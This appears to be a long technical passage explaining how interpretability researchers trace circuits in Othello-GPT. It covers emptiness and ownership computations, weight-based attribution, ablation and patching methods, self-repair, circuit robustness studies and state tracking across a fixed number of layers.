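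If layer 0 broadcasts which moves have occurred, the Othello table's entry $V^h_{q,m}$ should be strongly negative when *m* is the move on square *q*, and close to zero otherwise. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested the negative entries. For each move, they computed $W^h_{OV}e_m$, the vector that a layer-0 head writes when it attends to that move, and took its cosine similarity with the "empty" direction for the same square. The average over the 60 squares was −0.862.

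That is a very strong match, only about 30 degrees from exactly opposite. The result uses no games except those that trained the probe, so it can't be an accident of which games someone chose to test. But it covers only one head per square. The printed formula takes the head with the maximum cosine, which is the weakest match when the cosines are negative, though it was probably meant to take the strongest. Cosine also ignores length, so the result shows the direction of what the head writes but not how much it writes.

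The sign also makes sense, because a move list contains only occupied squares and no token indicates that C5 is empty. The heads only need to write "not empty" for the squares that players have used, and every other square can stay empty by default.

### Empty squares in real games

A table of weights shows what a head would write if it attended to a move, but not whether the head attends to that move in an actual game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg checked this in two ways.

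They first used 1,000 games to measure how well a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones before and after the first attention layer. Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 98.9%. The first figure is barely better than a rule based on the number of moves played. A rule that calls all 60 playable squares empty in the first half of the game and occupied in the second, and the four centre squares always occupied, is right 76.2% of the time. So before attention, the stream at each position holds almost no information about which squares earlier moves filled, and one layer of attention supplies nearly all of it.

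For the other check, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg took 4,569 partial games that included the move A4 and made a corrupted copy of each by replacing A4 with a different move that kept the game legal. They then projected each layer-0 head's output onto the "empty" direction for A4 and compared the two versions. Some heads reacted to the missing A4 only when one player had made the move, and some only when the other had. These heads attend to every second move, so each covers one player's moves.

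This comparison ties the effect to a single move, which an accuracy figure can't do. It is slightly flawed as a way of dividing the effect among heads, because Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg put each head's projection through a softmax and reported differences in probability, which don't add up across heads the way the raw terms do. The comparison also measures only how the heads' outputs change with the input, so it doesn't test whether anything later in the network depends on those outputs.

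*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note from a 2024 project by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, follows the circuit through individual games in more detail, starting with one where B3 is the 30th move. After layer 0, the score for "B3 is empty" is high before that move and low from then on. Lin and colleagues split the score into contributions from the input vectors, the attention output and the MLP output. The low score comes mainly from the MLP output at the position of the move, and from the attention output at later positions.

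Lin and colleagues then split the MLP's term by neuron. One neuron, L0N1442, had a large negative term only at the position where B3 was played. For B5 it was L0N1198. Every playable square seems to have exactly one such "move detector" in layer 0, whose term was more than 100 times the average size for the layer. They matched neurons to squares in one game and checked by hand that the matches held in 20 games. The detectors fire almost entirely because of the input vector of the latest move, and the attention heads contribute little. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found something similar in a much smaller Othello network with six layers and 1.2 million weights, where many layer-0 features respond to the latest move being on one particular square.

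It isn't obvious why Othello-GPT needs these neurons, since the input vector for B3 could itself point away from "B3 is empty". Lin and colleagues suggest that the network has capacity to spare. These neurons may help explain some of the errors that remain after the attention layer, because the 98.9% accuracy was measured just before the MLP. Getting only the latest square wrong every time would lower accuracy by one square in 64, or 1.6 percentage points, so the latest square could account for most of the missing 1.1 points.

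For earlier moves, the note splits the attention term by head. Head 2 supplies the signal for the previous move and head 3 the signal for the one before that. In the B3 game, at the position right after B3, nearly all of head 2's term comes from the B3 position. That contribution is the attention share, which is large for the previous position, times the bracket $w_q^\top W_{OV}x_s$, which spikes where someone played B3.

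All eight heads have a bracket of that shape. Any of them would carry the signal from the positions it attends to, so the heads differ mainly in which positions those are. Heads 2 and 3 concentrate on the most recent moves. Heads 0 and 7 spread their attention over moves an odd number of places back, and head 6 over moves an even number back, starting from two. This agrees with Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, whose two groups are heads 0, 2 and 7 and heads 3 and 6, after converting their numbering to start from 0 instead of 1. (The note's summary has head 5 in place of head 6, which looks like a slip.) They call the groups "yours" and "my" heads, apparently from the point of view of the player who has just moved. If "mine" refers to the player about to move, as it does for the discs, the names should be swapped.

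In one example game, Black follows "C3, C2" with D2. If the account is right, a different component marks each of these three squares as occupied at the third position. The detector neuron for D2 fires because D2 is the latest move, head 2 brings in C2 from one position back, and head 3 brings in C3 from two positions back.

One can also ask why a head looks where it does. In layer 0 an attention score, before scaling, has four parts:

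$$(e_{m_t}+p_t)^\top W_{QK}(e_{m_s}+p_s)=e_{m_t}^\top W_{QK}e_{m_s}+e_{m_t}^\top W_{QK}p_s+p_t^\top W_{QK}e_{m_s}+p_t^\top W_{QK}p_s .$$

A head that always attends one place back, whatever the moves are, must get its pattern mainly from the last part, which depends only on places in the list. For each head, this part is a 59 × 59 table that the weights determine completely.

The shares must add up to 1, so if a head divides its attention evenly among the moves, the "not empty" signal for each square weakens as the game goes on. With 29 moves, each one gets about 3.4%. The network evidently handles this, since the probe accuracy is so high, and Lin and colleagues noticed that the distinction between empty and occupied squares becomes clearer in later layers.

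The trace still has gaps. Lin and colleagues confirmed the transfer for moves one and two places back, but for earlier moves they relied on the attention patterns and the shape of the brackets. They also didn't check whether a move detector and the heads read the same part of a move's input vector. This would be easy to check by comparing the detector's read weights with $W_{OV}^\top w_q$, the direction in the input that matters to a head.

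### Why emptiness is easy

For the 60 playable squares, occupancy is a sum over the move list:

$$\text{occupied}_q(t)=\sum_{s\le t}\mathbf{1}[m_s=q],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1[m_s=q]$ is 1 if move *s* was on square *q* and 0 if it wasn't. The sum can't exceed 1, because nobody plays on the same square twice and no disc ever leaves the board. Each token therefore makes its own contribution, whatever the other tokens are. The order of the moves is irrelevant, and so is who made them. If a player has passed, heads that look at every second move no longer separate the two players cleanly, but this does no harm as long as between them the heads cover every move.

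An attention head computes this kind of weighted sum over earlier positions, so one layer is enough and the network needs no intermediate results. This is also why we can learn so much from the weights alone here, with only 60 moves to tabulate.

Ownership is harder to trace than emptiness. After "C3, C2", the colour of the disc on D3 depends on both moves and on what already stood on D3, E3 and E4. Later moves can change it again, so a head that copies "D3 is mine" from an earlier position may copy outdated information. *Exploring how othellogpt computes its world model* proposes that some heads do copy colours forward, and that the copying is strongest at positions where a disc has recently flipped. This would avoid the problem of outdated colours, but some component still has to compute the flips. A flip depends on several squares at once, which a weighted sum of separate tokens can't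 capture, so the trace has to go through neurons.

### What a neuron reads and writes

A neuron's read and write weights are vectors of 512 numbers, like the probe directions, so we can measure how much each one points towards a given square and content:

$$r_{q,c}=w_{\text{in}}\cdot\hat w_{q,c},\qquad o_{q,c}=w_{\text{out}}\cdot\hat w_{q,c}.$$

Here $\hat w_{q,c}$ is the probe direction for content *c* on square *q*, scaled to length 1. The 192 values of $r_{q,c}$ show what board the neuron responds to, and the values of $o_{q,c}$ show the change it makes. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) also uses cosine similarity to compare neurons with probes, in another eight-layer Othello network.

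The probe's predictions depend only on the differences between a square's three directions, so a single direction such as "D3 is mine" contains an arbitrary part that can still change the projections. Lee and colleagues remove this part by subtracting the average of the directions before making any comparisons. Taking the difference between two directions, such as "mine" minus "yours", also cancels it.

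The same projections can be used to interpret a virtual weight between two neurons. Let $u_1,\dots,u_{128}$ be directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, that span the part of the stream where the board is. Then

$$w_{\text{in}}\cdot w_{\text{out}}=\sum_{k=1}^{128}(w_{\text{in}}\cdot u_k)(u_k\cdot w_{\text{out}})+\text{remainder}.$$

The sum is the part of the connection that passes through the board. If the remainder is large, the two neurons are connected in a way that the probe can't detect.

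For example, an invented neuron reads "C2 is yours" and "D3 is mine", each with weight +1, has a bias of −1.5, and writes "D3 is yours". Each feature it reads is 1 when true and 0 when false. The table gives the neuron's total input and its activation for a ReLU and for the GELU that Othello-GPT uses.

| C2 is yours | D3 is mine | Input | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.10 |
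| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

With a ReLU the neuron is active only when both conditions hold, so it computes a logical "and". With a GELU it also writes a little of the opposite, "D3 is not yours", in the other cases. This effect nearly disappears when the read weights and the bias are larger. If we multiply them by 10 and divide the write weights by 10, the last row gives an effective 0.5 and the others almost exactly 0.

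This neuron would be useful in the game "C3, C2". White has just played C2 and Black is about to move, so C2 is "yours". If an earlier layer still records D3 as black, and therefore as "mine", the neuron corrects D3 to "yours".

But it would also fire in many positions where it shouldn't. The disc on D3 flips only because White has a disc on E4, at the other end of the diagonal, and the neuron doesn't read E4. Adding a read weight of +1 for "E4 is yours" and lowering the bias to −2.5 would fix that. The neuron would still be wrong if White had played C2 long ago and Black had since won D3 back along another line. To avoid this error, it would have to read whether C2 is the latest move.

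*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, from the same project as the note on blank cells, examines neuron L1N421, whose write weights push B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine". At one position, the neuron's input from layer 0 consisted of 0.998 from the input vectors, 1.504 from the attention heads and 1.121 from the MLP. L0N260, the move detector for A4, dominated the MLP's part. This gives a path from the token A4, through two neurons, to the recorded owner of C4.

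This path is only partial, however. L1N421 accounted for about 37% of the change in the C4 record that the note investigates, and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from A4 by way of the input vector and the detector. The product is about 22%, in line with the note's estimate of 20–25%. The attention heads' part, the largest of the three, came about equally from all heads, and the note does not interpret it. Such losses compound, so four steps that each explained 80% would together explain only 41%.

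### Where the arithmetic stops being exact

Every step so far has used sums and products that hold exactly, but only with something held fixed or left out.

Layer normalisation comes in whenever a head or neuron reads the stream. It subtracts the mean of the 512 coordinates and divides by their standard deviation,

$$\operatorname{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\bar x}{\sigma(x)},$$

and then applies a fixed scaling and shift that one can absorb into the neighbouring weights. For a particular game, $\sigma(x)$ is just a number that divides every term alike, so the split remains exact. It stops being exact when researchers use it to predict what would happen without some component, because removing the component changes $\sigma$ and with it every other term. And with weights alone, nobody knows $\sigma$ in the deeper layers. The differences can be large. Cao and colleagues report that after layer 5 the stream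 vector has a length of about 300 at the first position of a game and about 23 everywhere else. The same contribution therefore counts for about 13 times less at the first position. In layer 0 this isn't a serious problem, since one can work out $\sigma$ for each of the 3,599 possible input vectors.

Attention patterns raise a similar issue, because splitting a head's term by source position treats the attention shares as given. He and colleagues do this explicitly when they trace features through a head. The split shows what the head copied but not why it attended to those positions. To explain the attention itself, we can also split the scores before the softmax exactly, into a term for every pair of features across the two positions. The softmax then converts the scores into shares, so raising one score lowers all the other shares. The issue is less serious in layer 0 than it could be,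 because many heads there have attention patterns that hardly depend on the moves.

Deeper in the network, the patterns do depend on the game, and there are also far more paths. Elhage and colleagues showed how to multiply out an attention-only transformer into a sum over paths from input to output, each passing through at most one head per layer. With eight heads per layer and the option of skipping the layer, there are nine choices at each layer, so an eight-layer network has $9^8$, or about 43 million, paths. Othello-GPT also has MLPs, which can't be multiplied out.

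*Copy Suppression* (2023) tested how well a table computed from weights predicts behavior on real inputs. The table describes a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of tokens it attends to. The paper computed it by folding the first MLP into the input vectors and assuming that the attended position holds information about only one token. The table predicted that 84.70% of all tokens would be among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to them. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. The table was therefore a good guide despite its assumptions, but it failed in about a fifth of these cases.

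Neurons are harder to handle because, as with a nonlinear probe, there is no unique way to divide their output among the inputs. He and colleagues write the activation as $z\cdot\sigma(z)$, where *z* is the neuron's total input and $\sigma(z)$ is a gate (not the standard deviation above). They hold the gate at its actual value and divide *z* among the inputs. In the last row of the invented neuron's table, the gate is 0.69, so each condition gets a credit of 0.69 and the bias gets −1.04, which gives the correct total of 0.35.

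But these credits don't predict what happens if one removes a condition. Without "C2 is yours" the activation falls by 0.50, not 0.69. Without "D3 is mine" it also falls by 0.50. Without both it falls by 0.45, less than for either alone. No way of sharing out the credit can avoid this, because the neuron responds to the combination. He and colleagues call their measure an approximate direct contribution for good reason. (Another way through the MLP is to replace it with a transcoder, a wider and sparser substitute whose parts are easier to trace.)

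The last source of error is the probe, since the best directions for reading the board may not be the ones the network uses. For example, a network with a two-dimensional stream might write "C2 is empty" along (1, 0) and "C3 is empty" along (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads C2 without interference from C3 has to be at right angles to the second vector, so it points along (0.8, −0.6). A head that writes "C2 is empty" perfectly then has a cosine of only 0.8 with the probe's direction for C2. Similarly, the figure of −0.862 for empty squares doesn't have to mean that the heads write anything besides occupancy, since overlapping directions in the stream could produce it even if the heads wrote occupancy perfectly.

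The mismatch can also make a component look more relevant than it is. A probe learns to use any signal that helps on its training games, and neighbouring squares tend to fill up at related times. If the direction for a corner partly relies on the squares beside it, a neuron that writes only about one of those squares will also seem to write about the corner. Overlapping directions also produce interference weights, which are small virtual weights that do nothing useful for the network. Projecting a neuron's weights onto the board directions can't show what the part outside those directions does. For L5N1393, that part is 36% of what the neuron reads.

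## Testing a proposed circuit

Judging from its weights, a neuron such as L1N421 may appear to help record who owns C4, but this interpretation can be wrong because directions overlap and probes are imperfect. To check it, researchers change the component while the network runs and observe the effects downstream. The table lists the ways a circuit proposed to compute who owns D3 can pass or fail such checks.

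| Property | Meaning | Example for D3 |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removing the circuit damages the behaviour | Without it, the probe often gets D3's owner wrong |
| Sufficiency | The circuit works with everything else ablated | With only these components intact, the probe still gets D3 right |
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone gives the same outputs as the whole network, mistakes included | Where the whole network gets D3 wrong, so does the circuit |
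| Completeness | The circuit contains everything the network uses for the behaviour | Without it, the probe does no better on D3 than guessing |
| Selectivity | Removing the circuit leaves other behaviours alone | Without it, the probe still gets E3 right |

Barez and colleagues turn the first two into scores. If *M* measures performance on the behaviour and *S* is the circuit,

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M(\text{network without }S)}{M(\text{whole network})},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M(S\text{ alone})}{M(\text{whole network})}.$$

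They measure selectivity, which they call specificity, as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. They also recommend comparing the necessity and sufficiency scores with those of the same number of randomly chosen components, since removing any few hundred neurons may do some damage.

A circuit should also be small, because the whole network would pass every test in the table except the last. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used faithfulness, completeness and minimality to judge a circuit of 26 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small. The circuit performs indirect object identification, which means, for example, continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Their tests supported the circuit but revealed gaps in it. The task has since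 become a standard one for comparing methods.

### What to put in a component's place

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else, and each replacement can mislead in its own way.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This removes all the information in the output, but also any constant that the component adds in every game. Later layers may depend on that constant, so the damage can come from losing it rather than from losing information about the board.

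Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over many games. This keeps whatever is the same in every game and removes what varies. But the average may be a value that never occurs. For example, an equal mix of the outputs for "D3 is mine" and "D3 is yours" would represent a disc that belongs equally to both players.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output from another game. The component really produces these values, but they may be impossible in combination with the other activations. For example, the new output might encode D3 as empty while the rest of the residual stream still encodes a disc there.

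Activation patching is the same operation with a deliberately chosen second game. Suppose the first game is "C3, C2" and the second is "C3, C4". Black can then play C1, D2, E5 or F4 in the first, and B5, C5, D5, E5 or F5 in the second. Researchers save a neuron's activation from the second game and insert it into a run of the first. If the probability of D2 falls from about 25% towards zero, the neuron carries something that differs between the games. E5 is legal in both, so it serves as a control. The result is ambiguous because the boards differ on four squares (C2, C4, D3 and D4), and the neuron may respond to whether C2 is occupied rather than to D3's colour. Testing which one it responds to requires another pair of games.

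Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the patch matters. Putting the second game's activation into the first ("noising") tests whether the original activation was necessary. Putting the first game's activation into the second ("denoising") tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. If a neuron fires only when two inputs are both present, noising either input breaks the behaviour, but denoising one does nothing while the other is still wrong. If either input is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising one does nothing while the other is intact. After "C3, C4", for instance, E5 is legal along both the row through E4 and the diagonal through D4. Disabling the neurons for one line might therefore change nothing, and someone who tried only that could wrongly conclude that those neurons play no part.

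*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices in designing an ablation, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and at which positions to ablate. The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices, and finds that small changes in method can alter a circuit's faithfulness score considerably. A score therefore means little without a description of the ablation used to compute it.

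### Self-repair

Removing a component can also change what later components do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers of language models and found that another layer compensated. Similarly, when Li and colleagues edited a disc's colour in Othello-GPT, the next layer restored it. Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, but compensation can also occur in models trained without it, as McGrath and colleagues found.

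Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two numbers. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct token's logit through its own output, as in direct attribution. If nothing downstream reacted, ablating the head would lower the logit by that amount. The difference is the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

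For example, a head might have a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when researchers ablate the head. Later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3, so the ablation alone would make the head look less than half as important as it is.

Some of this repair involves no other head or neuron. The final layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor *S* that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to *S′* and every remaining contribution counts for more:

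$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If the original logit is 15 and the factor is only 2% larger before the ablation than after it, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, almost exactly as in the example. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. Zero ablation can exaggerate the effect. For one head that had been helping the correct token, setting its output to zero sometimes raised that token's logit.

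The rest of the repair comes from components that respond to the change. *Copy Suppression* ablated the three heads that copy the right name to the output in the indirect-object task. Two later heads normally push that name's score down. After the ablation they push it down less, which accounts for 39% of the repair.

Self-repair is usually incomplete, but it varies so much from token to token that no fixed correction can account for it. Sometimes the prediction improves after the ablation. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Measuring the component's direct effect helps, as does repeating the ablation with later components frozen at their original values.

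### Other inputs and other circuits

A circuit may also work only on inputs like those researchers used to find it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three people, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance, one model's circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

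Mixing the inputs doesn't solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues combined arithmetic with a task about which object is in which box, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the combined circuit apparently contained two mechanisms. A circuit that predicts moves well over all Othello games could likewise be several circuits, perhaps for different lines or stages of the game.

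Even on fixed inputs, many different circuits may pass. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits for the indirect-object task, penalising overlap with those already found. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each solved the task perfectly. The two shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. They also found a circuit of just three connections, and when they excluded any one of the three from the search, they could still find another good circuit.

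Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. Their results give some reason for caution. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. So the second circuit, though nearly whole, didn't perform the task with the rest of the network running. It may work only when the other connections are switched off. A search over some 32,500 connections might well find subnetworks that solve the task in ways the intact network doesn't.

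Different circuits may also describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five language models, using common and rare words. The circuits' connections were useful for words of any frequency, even though the circuits looked specialised by frequency. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper also found that many studies test a circuit with more connections than the one they report. Accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher when the test keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component instead of only the selected connections.

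The search method also affects which circuit is found. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits that two attribution methods found for the same tasks, scoring their overlap from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.23 for circuits made of whole components and 0.16 for circuits made of neurons. By comparison, one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

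The worse of two candidate circuits can have the better faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods and checked which one agreed better with the full model's answers on new prompts. With resample ablation, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13–24% of pairs, depending on the method. In a separate experiment, they made the candidates by replacing anything from a single component to 75% of a known circuit. On a number-comparison task, the worse candidate scored better in 4.4% of pairs with resample ablation and in 53.4% with zero ablation.

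They attribute these errors to altered signals outside the circuit. In 100 cases where the score favored the worse circuit, they restored some of the original signals, and the score then favored the better circuit in 96. They allowed a generous limit of 50 attempts per case, although each success also had to hold on new prompts. They judged which circuit was better using resample ablation, so their standard doesn't show how either circuit behaves in the intact network.

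### When do two networks share a circuit?

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (July 2026), Sheng and Fu tested how much such comparisons depend on the researcher's choices. They trained eight-layer transformers with about 416 million weights to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Four of the tasks need a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, and five combine rules. Names and irrelevant premises vary at random while the rules stay fixed, so a difference between circuits can't come from a change in the task. Some networks were dense, and in others training held between 25% and 90% of the weights at zero. They extracted three kinds of circuit: a compact one that preserves the predictions, a wider one that includes the surrounding routing, and one pruned until the loss reaches a set limit.

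They then compared a dense network with one that had 75% of its weights at zero. On proofs that both networks solved, the ten top-ranked attention heads overlapped by 0.666, but most of this overlap came from tie-breaking and so isn't evidence of a shared circuit. Many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, so it tended to pick the same ones in both networks. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028. The overlap for groups of connections was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random groups chosen in proportion to their scores.

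A high overlap can be just as uninformative. Repeated extractions from one network had an overlap of 0.78–0.80, but at 75% sparsity, random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75–0.77.

The ranking of training conditions by circuit size held up better, staying the same when Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. To test selectivity, they removed from the sparse network the parts of each combined-rule circuit that the single-rule circuits lacked. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed above 99%. The overlap figures show that an overlap score needs a stated tie-breaking rule and a random baseline. They aren't evidence that either network has several circuits for the same task, because they compare two separately trained networks.

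### Where the right answer is known

Some benchmarks avoid these uncertainties by building the mechanism into the network. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights, and InterpBench trains more natural-looking networks to follow the same circuits. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of these networks to test whether AI agents can explain a circuit once someone has located it. The best agent assigned the right type of role to 79% of components, but the best score for describing what they do was only 0.59 out of 1. The agents usually formed sensible hypotheses and then failed to test them properly. (The models behind them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the latest.)

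Nobody knows Othello-GPT's mechanism in advance, but a simple program can compute the exact board, the legal moves, and the line and end discs responsible for each flip. Natural language has no comparable answer key. Researchers can also generate as many games as they like, including pairs whose boards differ on chosen squares.

The program can also classify the network's errors. Cao and colleagues treat a move out of turn as a special case of a move that traps nothing, one that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn. This suggests a test of selectivity in which removing a circuit for emptiness should lead to moves onto occupied squares, whereas swapping "mine" and "yours" should lead to moves that are legal for the opponent. Such clear predictions make it easier to reject a wrong theory, as *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* does with its own account of how neurons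 compute flips.

### Replacing components with rules

Ablation shows that a component matters, but many wrong explanations of it would predict the same damage. A stricter test is to write the explanation as a program, replace the component's output with the program's, and run the network. For a neuron, the rule might be "output 1 if C2 was the last move, D3 was mine and E4 is yours; otherwise output 0". If the explanation is right, the network should predict moves as well as before on games that weren't used to write the rule. It should also do better than with the neuron removed or with a rule written for another neuron.

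*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) replaces attention heads in language models with Python programs. Another model writes the programs, which predict where a head attends from the text alone. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. When the programs were of the wrong type, replacing fewer than a tenth of the heads raised it by more than 1,000%.

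In one of the models, TinyLlama, deleting the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs until about a quarter were gone, so successful replacement up to that point is little evidence for the programs. Hayes and colleagues also began with the heads that their programs matched best. The programs replace only the attention pattern, and the OV matrices still determine what the head copies.

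*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* applies the same kind of test to Othello-GPT's neurons, but replaces the hand-written rules with decision trees fitted to the neurons' activations. If the rule in such a test uses the true board as input, it may correct mistakes in the network's record of the board and so perform better than the neuron it replaces. The test is fairer if the rule reads the board from the residual stream, as the neuron has to.

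## Tracking a changing state in a fixed number of layers

Someone following an Othello game from a list of moves can keep a board and update it after each move. Chawla and colleagues write the rule as a function *U* of the latest move and the board before it:

$$B_t=U(m_t,B_{t-1}).$$

Each board depends on the previous one, so a game of 59 moves is a chain of 59 updates. Othello-GPT has eight layers.

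### Why a finished board comes too late

An attention head in layer $\ell$ can read the streams at earlier positions, but only as they stood after layer $\ell-1$. Suppose the board after move 20 is complete after layer 5. Layers 6 and 7 can use it when the network processes move 21, but layers 0 to 5 can't. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes the general problem that each new state has to lie deeper in the network than the last, until the layers run out. At one update per layer, Othello-GPT would have the board after the first move in layer 0 and the board after the eighth in layer 7, its last layer, so it couldn't compute the board after the ninth.

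This restriction comes from how transformers are trained, as the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*. During play, the network has already computed everything about the first 20 moves by move 21. In training, however, it processes all positions of a sequence at once, one layer at a time. If layer 0 at move 21 needed the output of layer 5 at move 20, the network would have to process the moves one after another, and training would lose most of its speed.

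The restriction rules out a separate "flip calculator" that takes the current board and the latest move and works out which discs turn over, a design that a programmer would find natural. To find the flips at move 21, the calculator needs the owner of each disc, which depends on the flips at moves 1 to 20, so it would need its own earlier outputs as inputs. But a component in layer 4 can't read what layer 4 wrote at earlier positions. A single component therefore can't calculate the flips for a whole game, and copies in all eight layers could make only eight updates.

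Any information about ownership that a layer takes from earlier positions to work out the current board must therefore come from an unfinished computation. The intermediate boards may be provisional, with each disc's owner probably right but open to correction by later layers. Finishing one half of the board before the other wouldn't avoid the problem, since flips run along lines that cross both halves. Alternatively, an intermediate result can be exactly right but cover only part of the game.

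How serious the limit is depends on the updates. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats one pass through a transformer as a shallow circuit whose depth stays the same however long the input is. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a transformer of fixed depth can't follow a shell game, in which someone keeps swapping cups, through arbitrarily many swaps. The same holds for chess in certain notations. Both results assume a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that the circuit class TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Othello games last at most 60 moves, so these results about unlimited lists don't settle what eight layers can do. Mozer and colleagues also cite a proof that, for systems with a finite number of states, the depth needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

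### Combining updates in pairs

The logarithm comes from combining updates with each other before applying them to anything. Take five cups in the order ABCDE and eight swaps, where (1 2) means that the cups in the first and second places trade places:

```
swaps     (1 2) (2 3)   (4 5) (1 4)   (2 5) (3 4)   (1 3) (2 4)
round 1      BCADE         EBCAD         AEDCB         CDABE
round 2             ECABD                       DCAEB
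round 3                           BAEDC
```

Each string gives the result of applying that stretch of swaps to ABCDE. The last round applies the rearrangement DCAEB to ECABD. The first place gets the cup from the fourth, the second from the third, the third from the first, the fourth from the fifth, and the fifth from the second, which gives BAEDC. Carrying out the eight swaps one by one gives the same answer but takes eight steps instead of three.

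The method works because the grouping of the swaps doesn't matter, and because five letters are enough to describe the combined effect of any number of swaps.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used shuffles of three and five objects to find out which of four methods transformers learn.

| Algorithm | What position *t* holds after $\ell$ rounds | Rounds for 100 shuffles |
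|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The arrangement for early positions, only the latest shuffle for the rest | About 100 |
| Parallel | The arrangement, after a few rounds | The same for any length |
| Associative | The combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ shuffles | 7 |
| Parity-associative | The parity of all shuffles so far, and the rest of the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ | About 7 |

The associative algorithm is the method of the example, carried out at every position at once:

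$$h_{t,\ell}=h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\;h_{t,\,\ell-1}=a_{t-2^\ell+1}\cdots a_t ,$$

where $a_t$ is shuffle *t* and a product means doing one shuffle after another. The parallel algorithm works for three objects, where counting is enough, but not for five if the conjecture about circuits is true.

The parity-associative algorithm adds a shortcut based on parity. A shuffle is even or odd depending on how many swaps it takes, and the parity of a list of shuffles depends only on how many of them are odd. Counting the odd shuffles is a sum over the list, much like finding the occupied squares in Othello, so a few layers can compute the parity at any length. The parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, and the algorithm uses pairing to find the right one among the rest.

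### How to tell the algorithms apart

Li, Guo and Andreas trained models on lists of 100 shuffles to output the arrangement after each one. Most runs started from Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers. To see how information moved, they changed the first shuffle of a list and then restored the original activations at the first *t* positions of one layer. The number of positions they had to restore to bring back the right answer grew exponentially with the layer's depth, as repeated doubling predicts. In some models, restoring an intermediate number of positions brought back everything about the answer except its parity.

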